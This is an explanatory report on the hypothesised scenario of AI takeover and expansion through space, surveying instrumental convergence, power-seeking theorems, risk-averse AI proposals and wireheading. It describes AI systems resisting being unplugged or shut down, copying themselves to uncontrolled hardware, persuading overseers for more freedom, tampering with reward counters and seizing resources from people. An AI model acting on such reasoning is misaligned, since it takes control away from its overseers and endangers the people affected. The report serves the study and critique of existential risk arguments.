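# AI expansion through space and the fate of biological life: would machines destroy it, enslave it or spare it?

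## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

The AI expansion scenario is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems escape human control, spread through space to gather matter and energy, and destroy or subordinate biological life as they go. Philosophers, computer scientists and, lately, a few economists discuss it as part of the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. Nobody has seen anything like it happen. The case for it is an argument in several steps, and people who accept some of the steps often reject others:

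1. AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes (an AI takeover).
2. Their goals reward ever more resources.
3. They can expand into space.
4. The expansion harms biological life.
5. Nothing leads them to spare it.

The full scenario needs every link, so it is less likely than its least likely link. If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the full scenario has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 95 percent per link, the chance is about 77 percent. These figures can understate the risk to humanity, because a bad outcome does not require all five links. An AI that never left Earth could still kill everyone on it. Link 3 affects the scale of the loss and the fate of life elsewhere more than whether people survive.

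### Goals, intelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same definition in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He excluded Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded the scientific community, which achieves what no single person could but is too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

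In this literature, an AI system "wants" something if it picks the actions most likely to bring that thing about, which doesn't imply that it feels anything. It wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final one. For a system whose final goal is to prove theorems, getting faster processors is an instrumental goal. A final goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely, and open-ended if more resources always serve it better. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name instrumental convergence to the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including survival and resources. Link 2 depends on that thesis.

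Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users wanted it to have. Designers can specify the wrong goal, or specify the right one but train a system that performs well in training while learning to pursue something else. Some authors make a much stronger assumption. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes that a misaligned superintelligence gives human welfare zero weight. This settles a good part of link 5 in advance, since a system's goals could differ widely from what its makers intended and still give human welfare a little weight.

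Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This conflicts with a common first reaction, that a highly intelligent machine would see that a pointless goal is pointless. It also conflicts with the view of Mark Waser, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends toward ethics. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve any end. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty for grasping them.

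The reply works, but the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal. He added that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build in than human-like values. He made that judgement before today's language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of human writing and do not build around one simple hand-written goal.

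### From robot revolts to paperclips

Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers come to resent their masters, revolt, and kill almost everyone. The scenario in this report does not depend on resentment. As Bostrom pointed out in 2003, people do not willingly serve as slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to free itself. It could equally have a goal that has nothing to do with people. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if an AI does not care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

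An AI that is indifferent to people might still kill them deliberately because they could switch it off, much as a builder clears a wasps' nest without any grudge against wasps.

The idea that machines could fill space has a separate origin. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself, including its instructions. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler applied this idea to space travel. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, and Tipler argued that a civilisation able to launch one could in time reach every star in the galaxy. He was writing about aliens, and concluded that because we see no probes, no such civilisation exists in our galaxy. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec instead described machine descendants of humanity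 that outgrow us and spread outward from Earth, a prospect he welcomed.

These writers did not explain why a machine built for some modest purpose would set out into space at all. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The best-known version of this idea, the paperclip example, appeared in Bostrom's 2003 paper, though people usually trace it to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, whose top goal turns out to be making paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then "increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories. The 2014 passage, which Thompson quotes, is nearly the same, except that the machine turns matter directly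 into paperclips.

Bostrom used the paperclip example to isolate a mechanism, not to make a forecast. The silly goal makes it clear that the AI has no motive to harm anyone. The example assumes that the goal is open-ended, that the AI has no other goals to weigh against it, and that by the time anyone notices the problem, no one can intervene. An AI whose goal was to make a thousand paperclips, or to make paperclips and also keep people well, would need separate treatment.

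The general claim behind the example comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so careful design might prevent it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Built without great care, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on his website, lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways such systems would get what others own. Trade would leave the owners alive and paid, and domination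 would at least leave them alive, so a drive for resources does not by itself tell us what would happen to them.

Bostrom joined the two lines of thought in 2012. He argued that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to develop self-replicating probes under a very wide range of final goals, and that the likely result is a sphere of machinery expanding from its home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. He also observed that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". The paper thus contains links 2, 3 and 4. Later retellings tend to omit his qualification that an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

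The most prominent recent statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI (title as given in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). On the book's website, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title does not claim complete certainty.

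*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identifies three premises that the book states openly: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer also finds premises that the book barely defends, including that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. This premise is fair to question, because link 2 would not apply if people could build a very capable system that only answered questions.

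MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the danger in four steps, none of which involves space travel. It argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that wrong goals at that level are lethal.

### How AI systems could end up in charge

Every later link depends on link 1. Bostrom reasoned that the first superintelligence would probably be very powerful, and quite possibly unrivalled, because it would plan better than people and could invent technologies they do not have. It would also be software, so copying it would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware to run each copy.

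Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected what experts have said about how people might lose control of AI. In some accounts, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough, then suddenly seizes control. In others, companies, governments and armies hand over one decision after another because the AI is faster and cheaper, until people can no longer take the decisions back. These routes overlap, and a system might copy itself to hardware that its makers do not control, persuade its overseers to give it more freedom, or become so embedded in power grids and other essential services that switching it off would be disastrous.

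The same survey describes the camps that reject link 1. One expects superintelligence soon but thinks its operators will keep control of it, which would give the overwhelming power to a state or a company. Another expects AI to replace much human work without upending the economic and political order. Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon agree that an unaligned one would be uncontrollable. "Virtually all" deserves some caution, because their evidence is a selection of public statements and one of the four, Andrea Miotti, founded a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

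Thompson shows what changes if link 1 fails. In his first model, an AI that cares nothing for people needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI does better to buy. Its goals are as alien as before, but it buys the zinc because people can still punish theft.

### Four outcomes for life

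Amadori and colleagues include permanent subjugation in what they call the "extinction doctrine" because they consider it about as grave and irreversible as extinction. That grouping is reasonable for judging how bad things could get, but it is too coarse for judging what would actually happen, because different outcomes depend on different steps.

| Outcome | What happens | Links it needs | Where the chain breaks |
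|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Living things die out, by design or as a by-product | 1, 2, 4 and 5 on Earth; 3 as well for life elsewhere | Nowhere |
| Subordinated | Biological beings survive but no longer decide their own future | 1 | At 5: the AI has a use for them, or prefers to hold them under guard |
| Deliberately spared | The AI holds back and leaves life some room, at a cost to itself | 1, and usually 2 and 3 | At 5: some motive, such as slight concern or caution, outweighs the cost |
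| Left alone | The AI's projects pass life by | 1 | At 2 or 4: it wants little, or gets what it wants without doing harm |

Only destruction requires every link in the chain to hold. An AI could leave biological life alone without being kind, as long as it pursued its goals elsewhere. Link 3 could lead to either outcome, because space gives an expanding AI more resources to take and also other places to take them from.

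These outcomes can overlap. If an AI spares people but confines them to a reservation, it also subordinates them. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Amadori and colleagues quote, describes a future in which biological life of a sort survives, though few would call it a rescue. Bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of everything, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

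### Useful or useless

Enslavement is a kind of subordination in which an AI keeps people alive and makes them work without pay or the right to leave. Popular accounts often mention it alongside extinction, but the two rest on opposite assumptions about whether people are useful to the AI.

Thompson describes a slave-owning AI as one that holds a property right to what people produce and does not pay the market price for it. If it is patient, it will feed its workers, treat their illnesses and even educate them, as long as this raises the long-run yield. This all assumes that the AI wants what people make. Thompson deals separately with a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal from anyone, but whose projects could still do people great harm, as a factory's smoke does. He hopes that people might then pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer a system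 that needs nothing from them.

Writers disagree about whether a powerful AI would find humans useful. In Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the author Gregory Stock thinks a future AI would have no need to be rid of us because we are so useful. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to hopes of this kind in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book, saying that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". If Stock is right, extinction becomes less likely and exploitation more likely. People should not expect to be enslaved if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but they would then have no protection unless the AI cared about them.

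Both could be right at different times. An AI that had just taken control might still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and would have a strong reason to keep them working until it had machines that did the work better.

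## Why would an AI want ever more matter and energy?

Link 2 of the chain is the claim that an AI could achieve its goals better with ever more resources. The usual argument is that almost anything an agent might want to do takes energy, matter, computing power and time, so having more of these lets it do more, or do the same thing with less chance of failure. This argument does not assume greed or a survival instinct. Omohundro and Bostrom set out the standard version in ordinary prose. Others have since tried to prove theorems about it, and David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes what those theorems establish.

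### From chess to the stars

Omohundro counted space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as the basic resources, and argued that having more of them helps with almost every goal. The chess-playing robot in his example needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that getting resources early lets the robot use them for longer and keeps others from using them. The robot therefore has a reason to look for more, and to look beyond Earth, because "most resources are ultimately in space".

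The robot could also make better use of what it has. Developing a better search algorithm uses resources once, and the robot benefits for as long as it runs. Efficiency gives an AI that wants as many wins as possible more reason to acquire energy, because each extra joule becomes more valuable, but it reduces the amount that an AI with a fixed target needs.

All this assumes that the AI maximises expected utility: it scores every outcome by how good it is, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro defended the assumption by pointing to what inconsistent agents lose. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every trip and ending up where they started. Omohundro argued that competitors can exploit such faults, and that a self-improving AI would remove them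 before anyone did. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by leaving some inconsistencies in place and saves the effort of removing them. The AI that Bostrom expected to expand through space would have no rivals, so it would be in that position.

People often gather far more wealth than they need, largely for status, friends and influence. Bostrom thought that even an AI with no society around it would have reason to gather more than the computers needed to run its own mind and a virtual world. First, the value of resources depends on technology. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, new living beings, backup systems and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, expansion would take little effort once an AI could build a single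 working self-replicating probe. The probe's descendants could take over a large part of the observable universe, if no intelligent life already occupied it, so the extra resources would not need to be worth much to justify building the first probe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to fortify the planet and to build computers that work out how best to run it.

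An AI's reason to expand into space thus depends more on how few resources expansion takes than on how much the AI wants. Bostrom accepted that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot build probes with few resources, and that a latecomer may find everything taken. He also noted that a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology, for example because it had no use for it, because its final goal forbade it, or because it feared the technology would make things worse if its own control ever broke down. That fear seems to apply particularly to probes, since a machine that has been copying itself for a million years, many light years away, is hard to supervise. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* argues that a system will be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's, including its copies'. An AI that could not guarantee that its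 copies would keep its goal would therefore have some reason not to expand.

### Output, certainty and defence

These arguments run together three motives for gathering resources: to produce more, to be more certain of success, and to keep rivals away.

The simplest motive is greater output. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make twice as many from twice as much metal, so it has a reason to keep gathering matter as long as any is left.

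Even an AI with a small goal can want more resources to make sure it has achieved that goal. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can test whether they meet the specification, then test again in case the first test was faulty. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility, it will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that an AI whose only aim is to paint one particular car red could still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red.

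This is the weakest of the three motives, because it applies only if more matter can reduce the AI's remaining doubt. A second camera would help a lot in checking whether the first one works, but a millionth would add hardly any certainty. The extra checks must also be safe. If building an interplanetary industry to look after 32 paperclips might endanger them, the AI would do better to stop.

Defence is a harder motive to dismiss. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others as possible, ideally none, because a rival could destroy it or force it to divide resources. People might build such a rival at any time, which could push the AI to act before it is ready. A group of AIs that had agreed to share the universe would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.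 An AI might also want to guard against aliens who arrive millions of years from now.

An AI that needs only one power station must still keep others from taking it, so a modest goal does little to remove the defence motive. How much the AI should devote to defence depends on how likely it is to face rivals and how strong they would be. It might even do better to stay small, because an expanding sphere of machinery would be easy for any stronger rival to notice.

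### Two agents and a gamble

Suppose agent A values each item it makes equally, so a billion items are worth a billion times as much to it as one. Agent B wants one million items and no more, and it already has a 99.9 percent chance of getting them. Each can gamble by, for example, trying to seize control of the world. If the attempt succeeds, A makes a billion times as many items as it does now, and B's chance rises to 99.99 percent. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing.

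If p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, A accepts when p × 1,000,000,000 is greater than 1, which is any chance above one in a billion. B accepts only when p × 0.9999 is greater than 0.999, which is a chance above about 99.91 percent. Offered a 99 percent chance of ruling the world, A would accept and B would decline.

A's goal is open-ended and B's is satiable. B would still take the extra 0.09 percentage points if getting them carried no risk. It declines the gamble because, in its current circumstances, it has a lot to lose and almost nothing to gain. If people planned to switch B off, leaving it only a 10 percent chance of getting its million items, it would accept any gamble with even a slightly better chance of success. A satiable goal therefore makes an AI cautious only if the AI expects to reach the goal without conflict. A satiable goal can also be very large, such as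 acquiring a galaxy.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon described the same effect in an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is low, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 percent chance of the whole. If the maximum is as many copies as the universe could hold, it takes the gamble. If the maximum is far higher still, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. A trillion times more matter would not make its physics experiments a trillion times better, so it could again be fairly cautious about trying to seize the universe. Salamon concluded that Omohundro's resource drive is general but weaker than one might expect.

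*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving AI systems preferences like B's on purpose and then paying them to cooperate. In its main example, the AI's utility from a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

which climbs towards 1 and never gets there. Suppose this AI sees a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed, and a 51 percent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. A successful rebellion is worth almost exactly 1 to it, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, with the same 50 percent chance of taking the universe, would want more than half the universe as its price. If the 0.01 in the formula were ten thousand times smaller, the price of cooperation would be about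 $3.94 million, which a company could still afford for the work of a superintelligence.

This AI always gains something from another dollar, but it will not risk a small wage for a chance at the whole universe. So even if an AI would always like more, whether it tries to get more depends on how quickly the value of each addition falls and how risky it is to get.

*Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that payment will not hold back an AI that is nearly certain of winning. It won't hold back B either, once B's chance of winning passes 99.91 percent. Bostrom's point then applies, because an AI that already controls the Earth can launch a probe with few of its resources and perhaps at little risk. Satiable goals could therefore do a good deal to prevent an AI takeover, but much less to stop an AI from spreading through space after one.

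### Deadlines and impatience

A deadline can rule out expansion through space without making an AI safe to live with. An AI told to make as many paperclips as it can by Friday has an open-ended goal, but it has no use for even the nearest star system to the Sun, Alpha Centauri, which is more than four light years away. It may still want every factory on Earth so that it can make more paperclips before the deadline.

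Salamon considered an extreme case in which an AI cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take several seconds. But she noted that if a clock measures the time, the AI can tamper with the clock, and a more robust definition of time might lead it to try to build a time machine.

A less extreme form of impatience is discounting, in which an agent values a result less, by a fixed percentage, for every year it has to wait. It might seem that discounting must end expansion sooner or later. The value of future resources falls exponentially, and the speed of light keeps the supply from growing nearly fast enough to make up for it. Bostrom replied that the cost of future probes falls too. Say the AI launches a probe in year T at cost c, and the probe brings in resources worth r after a delay of d years. With a discount rate of i per year,

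present cost = c / (1 + i)^T
present return = r / (1 + i)^(T + d)

The launch is worthwhile if r/c is greater than (1 + i)^d. This condition does not depend on T, so a launch that is worthwhile today is just as worthwhile in a hundred million years.

The delay d still matters. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a probe that takes 20 years to produce a return must yield about seven times the resources put into it, which a whole star could easily provide. A probe that takes 1,000 years must yield more than 10⁴¹ times those resources. An impatient AI could therefore keep spreading from star to star without ever sending a probe to another large galaxy. Bostrom mentions the delay only as a constant factor, but over intergalactic distances that factor is enormous.

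### Is one open-ended preference enough?

An AI that gets its goals from training may well end up with a jumble of preferences, and Soares and Yudkowsky argue that this makes expansion more likely. Some preferences can be fully satisfied. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land keeps an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters. The same person may also want to make the world better, and that wish has no natural end. They write that "all it takes is one aspect of its myriad goals that doesn't satiate" for the AI to prefer to spend the rest of the universe on that goal.

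This claim is correct for free resources. Once the AI has met its satiable preferences, it will put anything left over toward the open-ended one, however weak that preference is. The exception is an AI that also has a preference that expansion would go against, such as a wish to leave certain things as they are. A large jumble of preferences is also more likely to include one of these.

The argument is weaker when the AI must take a risk to gain resources. Suppose its satiable preferences are fully met and worth 1 in total. It also has an open-ended preference, currently worth w, whose value grows in proportion to its resources. A gamble would multiply those resources by a billion if it succeeded and leave the AI with nothing if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the AI accepts when p × (1 + 1,000,000,000w) is greater than 1 + w.

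| Present value of the open-ended preference (w) | Lowest chance of success the AI accepts |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | About one in a million |
| One millionth | About 0.1 percent |
| One billionth | About 50 percent |
| One trillionth | About 99.9 percent |

An open-ended preference that accounts for a millionth of what the AI cares about is thus enough to make it reckless, and with a larger prize an even weaker one would be enough. On these assumptions Soares and Yudkowsky are right. But the result depends on the value growing roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, say 0.001. This preference is never fully satisfied either, but a billionfold increase adds only nine times that, or 0.009, so the AI needs a chance of success above 99.1 percent. Nobody has shown how likely training is to produce a preference whose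 value keeps growing roughly in proportion to resources. Most people have some wish that is never fully satisfied, and *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that diminishing returns are a large part of why so few of them try to take over the world.

Mixed preferences also complicate attempts to win an AI's cooperation by giving it what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AI systems the things they want that take few resources to provide, so that they need not misbehave to get them. The main drawback it identifies is that if an AI mostly wants such things but also wants to disempower its developers, providing them lets it concentrate on disempowering the developers. The paper compares this to a government that feeds its opponents and so leaves them more time to organise a revolt.

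Another proposal is to build a lazy AI, for instance one that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 99 percent chance of success. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that laziness makes people safer to be around, but they doubt that anyone could reliably build it into a very intelligent system. Such a rule would also allow a drastic plan, such as seizing a power grid, if that were the first the AI found that met the threshold.

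### An AI that rewrites its own goal

Telmo Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, raised the more basic objection that a sufficiently intelligent designed system would stop pursuing any goal. His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a nine-cell grid. The program's utility is 100 − n if the tiles are in order and −n if they are not, where n is the number of steps so far. From his starting position, the best plan takes two moves and scores 98. Menezes then lets the program rewrite its own utility function so that every position scores infinity. No series of moves can beat that, so the program rewrites the function and leaves the tiles alone.

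He expected any designed superintelligence to do the same eventually. Its makers could try to protect the utility function, but a superintelligence could, by definition, find ways around the protection that they had not foreseen. He made an exception for systems that emerge from open-ended evolution. Evolution weeds out whatever fails to persist, so those systems would keep competing and could replace us.

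Menezes's conclusion depends on which utility function is used to score the rewrite. He uses the new function, but the program still has the old one when it chooses. If the rewrite counts as one step, it scores −1 under the old function, because the tiles are still out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. A program that judges plans by its present goal will therefore solve the puzzle. Bostrom and Omohundro both expected advanced AI to judge plans this way, and so to protect its goals from change. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

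They did allow exceptions. Omohundro noted that an agent might give itself a real desire for revenge to deter attackers, and Bostrom noted that it might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Neither change would leave the agent indifferent to everything.

Menezes's objection is stronger against an AI whose goal is to raise its own score. If the chess robot's goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it can raise the number directly instead of playing chess. Omohundro discussed this as "wireheading", a name that comes from rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and pressed a button all day instead of eating. Changing the number wouldn't help the robot if its goal were to win games. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them, and it is unclear whether such a system would come to want the reward itself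 or the things that earned it.

Even an AI that wanted only the reward might gather resources. It would need memory to store larger numbers, power to run that memory, and protection from anyone who might reset the counter. People would be an obvious threat to it. It would be harmless only in the version that Menezes described, where the utility function is constant and no outcome is worse than any other, including the AI's own destruction.

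His title also contains the word "eventually". Menezes argued that the familiar dangers arise between human-level intelligence and what he called the protection limit, the level at which an AI can defeat the best safeguards people can put around its utility function. He noted that better safeguards raise that limit and so make the AI more dangerous. An AI still below the limit could take over the Earth, launch probes, or start an evolutionary process that continued after the AI became inactive. Developers would also affect the outcome, because a company has no use for a system that does nothing and would probably keep retraining it until it worked.

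## Do the mathematical results show that AI systems will seek power?

Chess robots and paperclip factories are only illustrations, and a sceptic can suspect that they were chosen to suit the argument. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to make the case without them by proving that having resources or keeping options open helps with most of the goals an agent could have. The main dispute is over what these proofs imply for the AI systems that companies train. The theorems support the claim that power would be useful to many possible agents, but none shows that a trained AI will try to take over the world. They bear even less on whether it would spread through space.

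### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents one of the earliest models. It divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and how many of its resources to put there. Actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total score.

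People live in one of these regions. The agent is indifferent to that region if it gives every possible state of it the same score, whether a thriving city or bare rock. In the model, even an indifferent agent usually doesn't ignore the region.

The argument depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it borrows to act in a region and yields extra. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later produce more than it took to build them. Suppose the human region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, and the resources it yields would let the agent do better in other regions than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the human region.

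The result extends to an agent that cares about the region to some degree. Let c be the gap between the best and worst scores the agent could give the human region, and g the extra score it could gain elsewhere with that region's resources. It will take them whenever

g > c

If c is 5 and g is 8, the agent has a net gain of at least 3, even if the human region goes from its best state to its worst.

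The agent has no reason to take anything if extraction uses more resources than it yields, or if it has no use for what it would gain. It may also hold back if extraction would lower the human region's score by more than it raised the score elsewhere. Plentiful resources elsewhere are not enough to make it hold back. Tipler asserted in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can mine both the asteroids and the Earth. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, so they doubt that taking this energy would use more than it yields.

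The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because "taking resources" covers any action that yields a net gain, including putting solar panels in an empty desert or trading profitably with the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only as long as trade brings in more than force. That is reasonable to expect of an indifferent agent, but the theorem itself does not show whether anyone in the region would survive.

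"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" also describes a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which an agent's caring about a region does not protect it. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions count for more than others. Suppose the human region reads 0110 and people want it to stay that way. If the region counts for nothing, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to work on, the agent burns at least three of the four cells. If the region counts for a lot, the agent may still change it against people's wishes, to 1111.

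This second outcome depends on the agent wanting 1s. The general model also allows an agent that scores the human region highly only when people have arranged it themselves. Such an agent could leave 0110 as it is.

Thorstad thinks the model adds little to what everyone already knew, that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. The model does not require the agent to place a low weight on the human region, and if designers set that weight high, the agent will move resources there from other regions. He also suggests simple safeguards. The AI could estimate the probability q that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and then multiply the action's value by q or q², or ignore any action for which q is too low.

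Multiplying an action's value by q would not restrain an agent with an open-ended goal. If an action is worth a billion and q is one in a thousand, multiplying by q still leaves a value of a million, and multiplying by q² leaves a thousand. A cut-off avoids this problem, but it works only if the AI estimates q honestly and follows the rule. That leaves open the original question of whether developers can build such an AI.

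### What most goals recommend

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are best for most goals, rather than choosing one goal for the agent. They used the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has a finite list of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and a very patient agent has a γ close to 1.

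They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from state s onward. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for patient agents. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

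Turner and colleagues define what holds for "most" goals by taking a set of rewards and shuffling which state gets which. They count an action as better for most reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that an action meets this condition when the futures it leaves open include a relabelled copy of those the alternative leaves open, provided that the agent can reach these futures only through the two actions. In this sense, keeping options open is optimal for most rewards.

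A companion result covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent will not end up in any given permanent state if it can reach several others. Shutdown is usually a single permanent state in these models, so the agent tends to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can move into it and reach one "game over" screen, or turn away and keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Turning away earns more reward under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

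In a small example, an agent can move in one step to any of four permanent end states, Off, A, B and C, whose rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four, and three quarters of such agents would avoid it. Shuffling a fixed set of rewards gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and Off gets the 4 in six of them.

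State A is also best only one time in four. Off usually loses because it is one state competing against a group of three, not because the agent is averse to being off. Turner and colleagues similarly note that, for any given spot in a room, a robot tends not to stay there forever.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite settings where the agent can see the full state of its world, while real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of theirs. Seeking POWER can even be the wrong choice for most reward functions, because POWER is an average, and a few very large payoffs can raise it without helping the majority. The claim most relevant to a takeover, that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, is a conjecture added at the end of the paper. Turner and colleagues say they do not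 yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. The theory suggests that a robot moving through a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer possible futures.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of this subject run together three claims of very different strength:

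- Some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, with catastrophic results.

He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The third claim, which an argument for an AI takeover needs, doesn't follow from the second either, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

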